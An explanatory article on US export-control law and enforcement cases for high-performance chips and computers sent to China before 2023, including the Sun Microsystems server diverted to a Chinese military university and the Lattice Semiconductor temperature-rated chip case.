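# Prosecutions for illegal exports of high-performance chips and computers to China before 2023

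## How US law controls and punishes exports of chips and computers to China

Between the 1990s and 2022, US authorities brought criminal and civil cases against companies, traders and engineers for sending high-performance chips and computers to China without permission. The goods ranged from servers to circuits built to survive radiation in space, and many went to institutes that worked for the Chinese military. Selling the same goods inside the United States was generally lawful. Selling them abroad was usually an offence because the seller lacked an export licence, a permit the government grants for a particular shipment to a particular buyer. In October 2022 the government extended this licensing law to the processors that companies use to train artificial intelligence, so the older cases are now the longest record of how authorities enforce the law.

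### Two lists and two departments

Two federal departments control exports of chips and computers. The State Department controls defence articles, broadly goods designed for military use, under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce agency, writes and enforces the EAR. It was called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002.

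The State Department's Munitions List describes kinds of equipment rather than naming products. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), an appeal by two traders who had shipped electronics to China, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, explained that a list of names would always have gaps because manufacturers keep changing their model numbers. One category on the list at the time covered components "specifically designed or modified" for use with certain military electronics, unless they were in normal commercial use. A microchip can meet that description without looking like a weapon. A manufacturer that is unsure can ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments before ruling and does not publish its rulings.

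Whether a chip can lawfully be sold to China depends largely on which of the two lists covers it. The United States suspended munitions exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and the State Department will not license any defence article for export there. No one can therefore lawfully ship a Munitions List chip to a Chinese buyer, but the seller of a dual-use chip can apply to BIS, which may approve the sale.

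### When a dual-use chip needs a licence

Under the EAR, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a Commerce Control List, which sorts goods, software and technology by technical description and gives each description a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Each entry also states one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology, nuclear non-proliferation or anti-terrorism. The Commerce Country Chart has a row for each country and columns for the reasons. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained in *United States v. Shih* (2024) that an exporter needs a licence if a reason for control that applies to the item is also marked for the destination country on the chart.

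The CA3338AD, a chip from the US manufacturer Intersil, shows how this works. It converts digital signals into analogue ones. Ordinary audio players and mobile phones contain converters too, but the data sheet gave this version an operating range of −55 to 125 degrees Celsius, which is more typical of military systems. From the account in *United States v. Wu*, an exporter classifying the chip in 2004 would have gone through these steps:

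1. Compare the data sheet with the control list. Converters rated for that whole temperature range came under ECCN 3A001, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.
2. Find the reason for control. It was national security, at the level that the chart calls "NS Column 2".
3. Read along the row for the destination. China had a tick under NS Column 2, so the chip needed a licence unless an exception applied. Hong Kong had a tick only under NS Column 1, and the chip could generally go there freely.
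4. Check where the chip would end up. Under the EAR, goods that pass through one place on their way to another count as exports to the second, so a parcel sent to Hong Kong for forwarding to Shenzhen was an export to China.

The last step caused the most trouble. The traders in *Wu*, whose company had shipped sixty of these converters in May 2004, argued that an exception for re-exports from Hong Kong covered the shipment. The First Circuit ruled that the exception protected Hong Kong merchants who sent goods onward, not the US company that had originally shipped them. Any other reading would have let exporters avoid the rules by shipping goods indirectly. BIS stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020.

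The same steps apply to computers, but with different measurements. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the deciding measurement was speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and BIS had to raise its limits repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster.

Many products match no description on the control list. These are classed as EAR99, and exporters can usually send them to China without a licence. But since 1997 BIS has also kept an Entity List of foreign organisations, at first those with suspected links to weapons of mass destruction and later others that it considered a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to send a listed organisation even EAR99 goods, and BIS usually refuses it. A processor that an unlisted company in Beijing could buy without a licence may therefore be illegal to send to a listed laboratory in the same city.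 In 2015 BIS added four Chinese supercomputing institutions to the list.

The intended use can also create a licence requirement. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the goods will help to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and since 2007 the same has applied to a specified set of goods for military use in China. "Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot ignore warning signs. Until June 2020, intended use could also work in an exporter's favour, because a licence exception called CIV let some items controlled for national security reasons go to civilian users in China. Intended use is probably the hardest of the three tests to police. A data sheet shows what a chip is, but the seller often has little except the buyer's statement to show how it will be used in China after delivery.

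### Civil penalty, denial order or criminal charge

If a US distributor ships sixty of those converters to Shenzhen without a licence, the government can respond in several ways and can use more than one at once.

BIS can handle a violation itself. It sends the company a charging letter, the company may ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the two sides commonly settle. The US Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, the penalty section of the current statute, allows a civil fine for each violation and does not require that anyone knew the rule. A company can therefore be fined because a clerk misread a data sheet. In setting the amount, BIS may consider how serious the violation was, how blameworthy the company was and how far it cooperated.

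BIS can also issue a denial order, which takes away the company's right to export and makes it illegal for others to knowingly supply it with US goods in breach of the order. In a settlement, BIS often suspends the order on condition that the company commits no further violations. For a business that depends on American parts, a denial order can be far worse than a fine. When BIS activated a suspended order against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, over a case about Iran and North Korea, ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had ceased.

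The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which means knowing that the export was unlawful. In *United States v. Shih* (2023), the Ninth Circuit said the government must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the export required a licence. The First Circuit noted that appeals courts had reached different results on how much a defendant must know under the Arms Export Control Act. It left open whether a jury may convict someone who deliberately avoided finding out that a chip was on the Munitions List.

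Defendants have often objected that the rules are too intricate to give fair warning. The objection has some force for microchips. The First Circuit conceded that a phase shifter, a small chip that adjusts the timing of a signal, may have no "self-evidently military purpose" to an ordinary person. But it rejected the argument because professional exporters can look up the rules and ask for a ruling, and the wilfulness requirement protects anyone who makes an honest mistake. The complexity of the law therefore rarely defeats a prosecution outright, but it makes the defendant's state of mind the main thing to prove. Prosecutors look for emails about licences, warnings from suppliers and paperwork that hides the destination. Without such evidence, a civil settlement is the more realistic outcome.

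Besides guilty knowledge, the prosecution must prove that the chip was on the relevant list on the day of the export. The First Circuit held that the jury must decide this and that an official cannot settle it afterwards by issuing a ruling. Someone who exports a chip in the mistaken belief that it needs a licence has not committed the export offence. A person who agrees to smuggle a controlled chip can be guilty of conspiracy even if the chip never leaves the country, because the crime is the agreement. The export statutes also punish attempts, and undercover operations depend on conspiracy and attempt charges because neither requires a completed export.

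Prosecutors often add charges that depend less on the control lists. Exporters must file a declaration for many shipments, formerly on paper as a Shipper's Export Declaration and now electronically. For most destinations, this requirement covers even EAR99 goods if they are worth more than $2,500. Naming a false recipient on the form can be a crime under the general false-statements law. A separate smuggling law, in force since March 2006, makes it a crime to fraudulently or knowingly export goods contrary to US law. BIS can bar anyone convicted under either law, or under the export statutes themselves, from exporting for up to ten years.

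### The statutes and their maximum penalties

The legal basis of the EAR changed several times, as did the penalties. Congress passed the Export Administration Act in 1979 as a temporary law. It lapsed from 1994 to 2000 and expired in August 2001. Each time, the president kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute written for economic sanctions. Most export crimes in this period therefore appear in court papers as IEEPA violations. Defendants argued that this arrangement misused emergency powers, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2023, as it had rejected a similar one in 1982. The Export Control Reform Act, which took effect on 13 August 2018, gave the EAR a permanent statutory basis.

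The change of statute altered the definition of the crime as well as the sentence. The Export Administration Act had a lesser offence of "knowing" violation, which carried up to five years in prison. *US Export Penalties*, by the compliance company eCustoms, describes this offence as an intentional act without a specific intent to break the law. IEEPA has no lesser offence of this kind, so once the older act had expired, a prosecutor who relied on the export statute alone had to prove wilfulness.

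The table gives the maximum penalty for each violation, before adjustment for inflation. The IEEPA figures come from the amendment history in the US Code's *§ 1705. Penalties*.

| Law | Period | Maximum prison term | Maximum civil fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration Act | To August 2001, with gaps | 5 years if knowing, 10 if wilful | $10,000, or $100,000 for national security items |
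| IEEPA | To 8 March 2006 | 10 years | $10,000 |
| IEEPA | 9 March 2006 to 15 October 2007 | 20 years | $50,000 |
| IEEPA | From 16 October 2007 | 20 years | $250,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Export Control Reform Act | From 13 August 2018 | 20 years | $300,000 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Arms Export Control Act | To June 2010 | 10 years | $500,000 |
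| Arms Export Control Act | July 2010 to 2022 | 20 years | $500,000 |
| Smuggling from the United States | From March 2006 | 10 years | None |
| False statements | Whole period | 5 years | None |

The largest criminal fine under IEEPA also rose in October 2007, from $50,000 to $1 million. Congress applied the new civil limits to pending cases and the new criminal limits to any case that began after the change. Despite that wording, the higher criminal limits cannot apply to earlier crimes, because the Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. The date of the export therefore matters when comparing sentences. A trader who shipped chips in 2005 faced a maximum prison term under IEEPA half as long as a trader who shipped the same chips in 2007.

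For companies, the most important change was the 2007 rule that lets a civil fine reach twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 BIS announced that Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, and its Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China. The law firm Fenwick, in *Applied Materials Pays 252 Million Penalty Export Violations Involving SMIC*, counted 56 shipments worth about $126 million, so the penalty was twice their value. The flat limit is now $374,474 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*, and would have allowed a fine of about $21 million for the same 56 violations. Under the IEEPA limit in force until March 2006, the maximum would have been $560,000. Small civil fines from the early 2000s therefore reflect the low legal limit as much as how seriously officials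 took the conduct.

*H.R. 5853* (Congress Docket, 2025), a House bill, would further raise the civil limit to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to 0 in April 2026. The time limit for bringing a case was five years for most of these offences until April 2024, when Congress extended it to ten for IEEPA but not for the Export Control Reform Act. *Ten-Year Statute of Limitations for Export Control Violations* (Mackenzie, 2026), an amendment proposed by a Pennsylvania congressman, would apply the ten-year limit to that Act too. The longer limit matters because investigators may take years to learn that a chip has reached a Chinese institute.

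Prison sentences usually fall far below the statutory maximum, largely because of the federal sentencing guidelines. The US Sentencing Commission assigns each type of crime a base offence level. The judge adds or subtracts points for factors such as the defendant's role or a guilty plea, then finds the sentencing range in a table that also accounts for criminal record. Since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* (2005), the range has been advisory, so the judge must calculate it but may impose a sentence above or below it. For EAR violations, the base level is 26 if the defendant evaded national security controls and 14 in most other cases. Without adjustments, the range for a first offender is 63 to 78 months at level 26 and 15 to 21 months at level 14.

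### The October 2022 controls

The period ends with the controls on advanced computing chips for China that BIS announced on 7 October 2022. BIS created two new codes, ECCN 3A090 for AI accelerators, which are processors built for training and running AI models, and ECCN 4A090 for computers that contain them. In its original version, 3A090 covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's A100, then a standard processor in commercial data centres, scored 4,992.

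The older entries for chips had mostly covered those with unusual properties, such as tolerance of extreme temperatures or radiation, that few civilian customers needed. A mass-market data-centre processor could generally go to a Chinese internet company without a licence, and the seller faced legal risk if the buyer was on the Entity List or worked for the military. Under the new rule, a chip's performance alone was enough to require a licence, so exporting an A100 to China required one whether the buyer was a university, a cloud company or a weapons institute. BIS also extended the controls to many chips made abroad with US technology, which was essential because factories in Taiwan produced most of them. It also required a licence for a much wider range of goods if the exporter knew that they would go into a Chinese supercomputer.

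BIS has revised these rules several times since, most recently on 16 November 2026. That revision added controls on advanced semiconductors and on some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

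## The Sun Microsystems server found at a Chinese military university, 1997 to 2003

In February 1997 Sun Microsystems, a Californian maker of servers and workstations, shipped a computer to its reseller in Hong Kong. Six weeks later the reseller sent it on to a military university in Changsha, in southern China. Sun did not have the licence it needed to supply that customer. The case took almost seven years to close. By then the US government had raised the speed limit for such unlicensed sales to many times the server's speed.

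### The 2,000 MTOPS limit

A computer's rating in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) was a peak speed calculated from the design and number of its processors, so it was a poor guide to how fast the machine would run a real program. In 1988 an exporter needed a licence to send a computer of 12.5 MTOPS or more to most countries, and a machine of 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer. The Commerce Department raised the supercomputer threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994 but still generally refused licences for China. This history comes from the Cox Committee (1999), a select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, that investigated transfers of American technology to China.

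In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the policy and sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy computers of any speed without a licence. Countries in Tier 4, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. China was in Tier 3 with India, Pakistan, Russia and dozens of others. For these countries the rule depended on both the speed and the buyer:

- Up to 2,000 MTOPS, the seller generally needed no licence.
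- Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the seller needed a licence if the buyer was military or worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Civilian buyers needed none.
- Above 7,000 MTOPS, the seller needed a licence for any buyer.

The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They concluded in 1995 that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available for governments to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. The Cox Committee objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for these conclusions. Goodman acknowledged that the government lacked good enough data to assess how countries of concern might use such machines.

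The committee also could not say how much a computer just above the lower limit would help a weapons designer. It thought that machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could run useful two-dimensional models of a nuclear explosion. A full three-dimensional model needed about a million MTOPS.

### Screening by sellers and checks after delivery

The 1996 rules left the seller to decide whether a Chinese customer was civilian. Before then, almost any unlicensed export of a supercomputer was automatically a violation. Under the new rules, according to the Cox Committee, the Commerce Department had to show that the seller knew or had reason to know about the buyer's military or weapons work.

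US companies sent China 23 unlicensed computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Sellers had to report who received each machine, but some named a distributor as the end user, so officials had no record of where the computer had gone.

Congress was already trying to tighten the rules when the Sun case became public. In July 1997, The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* reported that the House had voted in June to restore stricter controls. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, Congress eventually kept the tiers but added two safeguards for computers above 2,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3 countries.

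The first was advance notice. A seller had to tell the Commerce Department about each proposed sale, and needed a licence if any of several departments objected within ten days. A Defense Department study in November 1998 found that when officials had no information about a buyer, they assumed it was legitimate. The study also warned that a customer could buy a machine below the 7,000 MTOPS limit and add processors later without further notice.

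The second safeguard was a check on every such computer after delivery. China had refused these checks since the early 1980s, citing sovereignty. It agreed to cooperate in June 1998, but the Cox Committee thought its conditions made the agreement useless. China could decline any request, one of its own ministries would do the checking, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation. No check could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. Iain Baird, a Commerce Department official, described the arrangement more favourably, saying that the ministry carried out its checks with the US commercial attaché present.

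By 12 November 1998 the two governments had completed one check. The agreement did not cover machines shipped before it took effect, or those that civilian buyers received without a licence, which made up the majority. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report by Congress's research service, the backlog of computers to be checked had reached about 700 by January 2002. Some of them were by then too slow to be worth controlling. A completed visit mostly confirmed where a computer was. To find out how it was being used, inspectors would have needed to examine its internal records, and they had no specific training in computers.

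### How the server reached Changsha

The computer was an Enterprise E5000 server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. It had 14 processors, according to China Economic Review's *Sun settles over server sale*. A civilian customer in China could have bought it without a licence, but a military customer needed one. The server averaged a little under 200 MTOPS per processor, so the same model with ten processors would probably have fallen below the limit for military customers.

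Automated Systems, Sun's reseller in Hong Kong, sold the computer in the last week of December 1996. The stated buyer was a technical institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the main state research organisation. The Cox Committee found that, before delivery, the computer was resold to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology.

Sun's freight forwarder filed the export declaration on 6 February 1997, listing the reseller's warehouse as the final recipient and Hong Kong as the final destination. Sun shipped the server the next day. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, alleged in its charging letter to the reseller that Automated Systems forwarded the server to Changsha on about 19 March.

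An investigation had begun by the end of that month. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) alleged that Sun Microsystems California, one of two Sun subsidiaries in Hong Kong, had caused a false statement to reach investigators on about 31 March. According to the statement, a "China Scientific Inst." had the server and was using it for "city electricity". The bureau made the same allegation against the other subsidiary, Sun Microsystems China.

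In June the reseller gave Sun a different explanation, saying it had understood the customer to be an educational institute in "Wuhan Province". No such province exists. Wuhan is a city in Hubei, and Changsha is the capital of neighbouring Hunan.

Frank Deliberti, a senior export enforcement official, asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute and passed the answer to Sun, which began trying to get its computer back. The embassy also consulted China's trade ministry, which at first denied that the institute had any military links. The ministry later said that the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company that reportedly belonged to China's defence industry commission, and that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. It added that the end-use statements were fictitious and that the Changsha institute did not exist.

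On 14 July BIS served Sun with a subpoena for documents about the sale. One of them was a letter that gave the customer's stated use as "Education Only". Before Sun submitted the letter on about 23 July, an employee changed those words to "Electricity City", which made it consistent with the statement investigators had received in March.

The server was back in the United States on 6 November 1997, about eight months after it had left Hong Kong. The Chinese government had officially declined to help recover it. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, cited the discovery of such cases as proof that the safeguards worked. Henry Sokolski of the Non-Proliferation Policy Center in Washington told The Christian Science Monitor that the department had yet to show it had the control it claimed. The case lends some support to both views, because officials found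 the server and Sun recovered it, but the export paperwork would have led officials to a warehouse in Hong Kong.

### The institute's other name

In its final orders against Sun and its subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a second name for the institute, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is a university of the Chinese armed forces. NUDT was called the Changsha Institute of Technology in the 1970s, which probably explains the alias. When BIS announced the settlement, it said the institute offered courses in missile and rocket research.

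NUDT also builds supercomputers. In 1997, the year the Sun server arrived, China unveiled the university's Galaxy III, which used Western microprocessors and ran at about 10,000 MTOPS. The Sun server had roughly a quarter of that speed, so it cannot have given the university a level of computing power it lacked, though it may still have been useful for writing software or for routine work.

Sellers could miss that the buyer was military because the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) also used the name "Changsha Institute of Science and Technology," which sounds like an ordinary college. Sun's orders covered both names, but the reseller's order used only the civilian-sounding one. BIS did not put NUDT on the Entity List until 2015, and the university's use of other names came up again in a later case over chip-design tools.

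### The charges and the $291,000 settlement

BIS charged the reseller in July 2001. It charged Sun and the two subsidiaries over the Changsha server on 31 January 2002, a week before the five-year time limit ran out. Sun also faced charges over two 2,475-MTOPS servers it had exported in December 1997 for the Egyptian Army, again without a licence. A third charging letter listed 19 failures to follow the terms of export licences or keep proper paperwork in 1998 and 1999.

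All four companies settled in December 2003. The Sun companies and the reseller neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003), Sun and its subsidiaries paid $291,000 in total, and Automated Systems paid $22,000.

| Company | Conduct | Charges settled | Fine |
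|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Microsystems, Inc. | Server sent to Changsha | 3 | $33,000 |
| Two Hong Kong subsidiaries | Helping with the Changsha export | 2 | $22,000 |
| Sun Microsystems, Inc. | Servers for the Egyptian Army | 2 | $22,000 |
| Sun Microsystems, Inc. | Licence conditions and paperwork, 1998–1999 | 19 | $209,000 |
| Sun Microsystems, Inc. | Missing paperwork for a 2002 export to Syria | 1 | $5,000 |
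| **Sun companies, total** | | **27** | **$291,000** |
| Automated Systems | Forwarding the server to Changsha | 2 | $22,000 |

Over two-thirds of the Sun companies' payment was therefore for charges about licence conditions and paperwork. Seven of those 19 charges were for not sending the Commerce Department copies of shipping documents after exporting under a licence. Six were for naming an intermediary as the final recipient. Three concerned upgrades for Colombia and Venezuela that Sun could not show had reached the approved customers. The last three were for missing records and a false declaration. Some of these charges also involved China. For example, Sun had a licence to send a 2,062 MTOPS computer there in September 1998, but declared that it needed none and did not keep the shipping papers.

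The four companies paid $77,000 altogether for the unlicensed export to Changsha, and Sun paid the same amount for the seven sets of missing copies. The amounts matched because BIS imposed the legal maximum of $11,000 per violation on every charge in the table except the one about Syria. For those charges, the total fine depended on how many violations BIS could count and not on how serious they were, so Sun paid $11,000 for altering a document under subpoena and the same for failing to post a form.

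BIS also dropped some of its charges. It had charged Sun with four violations over the Changsha server, each subsidiary with three, and the reseller with two. The maximum fine for all twelve would have been $132,000, so even proving every charge at a hearing would have made little difference to a company with annual revenue of about $11 billion.

BIS charged the reseller with knowing, or having reason to know, that the Changsha shipment needed a licence. It did not charge Sun itself with such knowledge over that server, though it did over Egypt. BIS had accused both subsidiaries of conspiring to hide the buyer's identity, but it settled with them on the lesser charge of aiding an unlicensed export, so no judge ruled on who in the Sun group knew where the computer was going.

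The more serious threat was a one-year denial order, which BIS suspended from the start on condition that Sun paid on time and committed no further violations. For one year, Sun could not deal with NUDT or the Egyptian Army without permission, except to service the army's existing machines. The subsidiaries and the reseller accepted similar one-year bans on dealing with the Changsha institute, and the reseller had to report its computer exports to mainland China.

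### How the speed limit overtook the case

By the time Sun settled, its server was slower than an ordinary office computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, two to four times the speed of the E5000.

The law changed before BIS charged anyone. In July 1999 the Clinton administration announced an increase in the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 countries from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect in early 2000. After that, the speed rule would not have stopped Sun from sending the same server to the same university, although a separate ban on knowingly helping missile or nuclear weapons work still applied. Later in 2000 the administration stopped distinguishing between military and civilian buyers in the computer rule. The general limit for China was 85,000 MTOPS when BIS charged Sun in January 2002 and rose to 190,000 that March.

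The new limits did not excuse Sun, because exporters must follow the rules in force on the day of shipment. Sun also had to answer for other conduct, including the altered letter. But the changes make the case weaker evidence of harm, because within about three years of the sale, officials no longer thought a computer of this speed needed a licence, even for the Chinese military.

People disagreed about whether the administration was right to move so fast. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the administration had based its increases on what was widely available and had not clearly explained which military uses it still wanted to prevent. The computer industry argued that controls on common machines only shifted sales to foreign competitors.

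MTOPS had technical problems as well. The rating left out how quickly a computer could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors, both of which strongly affect performance on large problems. A buyer could also exceed the limit by linking several uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Speed also had no simple relationship to military value. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeated the well-known example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, which engineers had designed on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, about a third of the Sun server's rating.

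Three expert reports in 2000 and 2001 recommended dropping the MTOPS measure, but in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the notice and inspection rules of the 1998 act. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. This measure counts floating-point calculations, the main kind used in scientific work, in trillions per second.

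### Criminal cases over other computers

The low limit on civil fines did not apply when the Justice Department brought a criminal case. On 31 July 1998, IBM's Russian subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 counts over the export of computers for Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The court fined it $8.5 million, according to USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998). The fine was about four times the value of the computers. It was also the legal maximum, since a general federal law allowed fines of up to $500,000 per count for a felony by a company. The civil fine for the same exports was $171,000, also the maximum.

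The prosecutors had unusually good evidence of what the company knew. IBM had applied for a licence to sell the laboratory a different computer in February 1996. The German government, whose permission IBM also needed because the machine would ship from Germany, refused in May. The subsidiary then sold 16 computers through a Russian intermediary without asking for a licence, and one of its employees helped install them at the laboratory in November. By then the Commerce Department had also told IBM that it would not approve the original application, but the subsidiary still sold the laboratory a 17th computer. Court papers described by Miller (1998) showed that the subsidiary had told IBM headquarters the machines were for oil field research.

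Silicon Graphics, another Californian computer maker, pleaded guilty in 2003 to two felonies for sending four computers to a different Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in 1996. It paid a criminal fine of $1 million and a civil fine of $182,000, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced. The Arms Control Association valued the computers at $650,000. Silicon Graphics had not asked the government for permission to sell them. Around the time of the shipments, the government was turning down requests from IBM and Hewlett Packard to sell equally powerful machines to the same laboratory, according to testimony in Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*.

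Prosecutors also brought criminal cases over computers bound for China, though against much smaller companies. The Cox Committee listed three. New World Transtechnology of Texas admitted sending computers to a Chinese nuclear equipment factory in 1992 and paid a $10,000 fine. Lansing Technologies of New York pleaded guilty over a 1992 export. Digital Creations of New Jersey was fined $800,000 in June 1997 over a Digital Equipment Corporation computer, more than ten times what the four companies in the Sun case paid over the Changsha server. Compaq, a far larger manufacturer, settled a civil case over exports to China and other countries for $55,000.

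Whether the government brought a criminal or a civil case therefore mattered much more than the speed of the computer. Sun may have avoided prosecution over the export itself because the evidence of what it knew was weaker. The stated buyer was civilian, and the reseller in Hong Kong arranged the delivery. It is harder to explain why Sun was not prosecuted over the altered letter, because knowingly giving federal investigators a false document can itself be a crime.

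Criminal fines did not recover the goods, either. Russia refused to return the IBM machines and in 1999 moved them from the weapons laboratory to a civilian computing centre nearby. The Sun server was recovered, although the penalty in that case was much smaller. BIS suspended the denial orders against Sun, IBM's subsidiary and Silicon Graphics, so none of the three manufacturers lost its right to export.

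### The Silicon Graphics sale to the Chinese Academy of Sciences

In spring 1996 Silicon Graphics sold the Chinese Academy of Sciences a computer of about 6,000 MTOPS, more than twice as fast as Sun's server, without obtaining a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Missile Site Gets U.S. Supercomputer* argued that the Academy was not a purely civilian customer. Its institutes had helped to develop the flight computer for an intercontinental nuclear missile in the 1970s and had worked on torpedo guidance and uranium enrichment. Joseph Dinucci, a Silicon Graphics executive, replied that the company was comfortable with the sale and had not needed a licence.

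The Academy also does much ordinary science, and it bought the computer with a World Bank loan. But it said that major scientific institutes across China could use the computer. A weapons researcher could therefore have benefited from it without diverting it, and an inspector checking its location would have found nothing wrong.

Officials never publicly treated the sale as a violation. When Silicon Graphics settled in 2003, the only China-related problem BIS mentioned was a failure to report exports. The institute named as the original buyer of the Sun server belonged to the same Academy. If the server had stayed there, Sun could probably have defended its sale in the same way.

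## Lattice Semiconductor's programmable chips: a company fined in 2004 and a sting in 2012

The speed limit in the Sun case was out of date within a few years, but the limit on the temperatures a chip could tolerate hardly changed for a decade. The temperature limit led to two cases over chips from Lattice Semiconductor, a manufacturer in Hillsboro, Oregon. In 2004 Lattice paid $560,000 to settle charges that it had exported chips and technical data to China without licences. In 2012 prosecutors announced charges against two men in China who had tried to buy Lattice chips in the name of a New York company. Lattice helped with the investigation, and agents seized about $414,000 of the men's money, but the men stayed in China.

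### What programmable chips do

A programmable logic device (PLD) is a chip whose circuits the customer can configure, whereas a chip's circuits are normally fixed in the factory. It contains small, general-purpose logic circuits, and the customer chooses how to connect them. An engineer describes the desired circuit in a specialised language, and software turns the description into settings that make the chip work as that circuit once they are loaded. The simplest PLDs replace a handful of basic logic chips. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), the large modern kind, can hold an entire signal processor.

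Designers of radars and missiles use these chips partly to save money. Designing a custom chip is expensive and makes sense only if the maker will produce a great many, but a missile programme may need a few thousand at most. With a PLD, the designers can buy a standard part and correct a mistake by loading new settings. FPGAs also suit radar because they can perform many steps of a calculation at once, which helps them process a continuous stream of echoes.

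Makers of telephone networks, medical scanners and factory machinery buy programmable chips for the same reasons, so officials could not tell from the type of chip alone whether a Chinese buyer was likely to be military.

### Why the limit was on temperature

The 2001 version of *Category 3*, the electronics chapter of the Export Administration Regulations' control list, covered programmable chips in two ways. One paragraph dealt with size and speed. It applied to any PLD that had more than 30,000 logic gates (the basic elements of a digital circuit), had gates that passed on a signal in less than 0.4 billionths of a second, or could switch more than 133 million times a second.

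The other paragraph, which included ECCN 3A001.a.2.c, applied to a PLD regardless of its speed if the manufacturer rated it for use above 125 degrees Celsius, below −55 degrees, or across the whole range between the two. The same rule covered the converters in the *Wu* case.

For sales to China, the temperature paragraph was the stricter of the two. The CIV exception for civilian users covered chips that exceeded only the size and speed limits, but not chips with the wide temperature range. A seller could therefore send a large, fast FPGA to a Chinese telephone company without a licence, but needed one to send the same company a small, slow PLD built for extreme heat and cold.

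Officials treated a chip's temperature range as a sign of military use. Electronics in an aircraft or missile may sit on a hot runway and soon afterwards be in very cold air at high altitude. Manufacturers commonly rate chips for office equipment from 0 to 70°C and chips for factories from −40 to 85°C, so few civilian customers need the military range. The rule made an exception for chips used in civilian cars and trains, which also get very hot or cold.

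The temperature limit was also easier to maintain than a speed limit. By 2009, according to a later version of *Category 3*, officials had tightened the definition of a fast gate from 0.4 to 0.1 billionths of a second but left the temperature figures unchanged. But the temperature limit also continued to cover military-grade versions of very old designs.

Manufacturers also guarantee a chip only within its rated temperature range, but it may work well outside that range. They often sell the same circuit in a cheap plastic package and in a more heavily tested ceramic one. A buyer can test ordinary chips and keep the ones that survive. The rule probably did more to deny Chinese weapons designers guaranteed parts than the technology itself.

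### The charges against Lattice

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged 12 violations by Lattice. Six of the alleged violations were shipments of extended-temperature programmable logic devices to China through Hong Kong between April 2000 and July 2001. In its announcement, BIS called the chips "military grade" but did not name the buyers or say how they had used them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2004).

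The remaining six charges concerned technical data, which has its own code, ECCN 3E001. One was for sending data to China between August 2000 and September 2001. The other five were for releasing data inside the United States to Chinese nationals who worked for Lattice and whom the company had brought from China for technical training.

Such a release is called a "deemed export". A company that needs a licence to send a technology to a country also needs one to disclose that technology to a citizen of that country in the United States. The law treats the disclosure as an export because an engineer can carry the knowledge home. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt, so Lattice could have given an American employee the same training without a licence.

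The rule depends on the person's nationality and immigration status, regardless of what they intend to do with the knowledge. It is difficult to enforce because a training course may leave no record outside the company's own files, whereas a shipment of chips usually leaves a customs declaration and an airline record.

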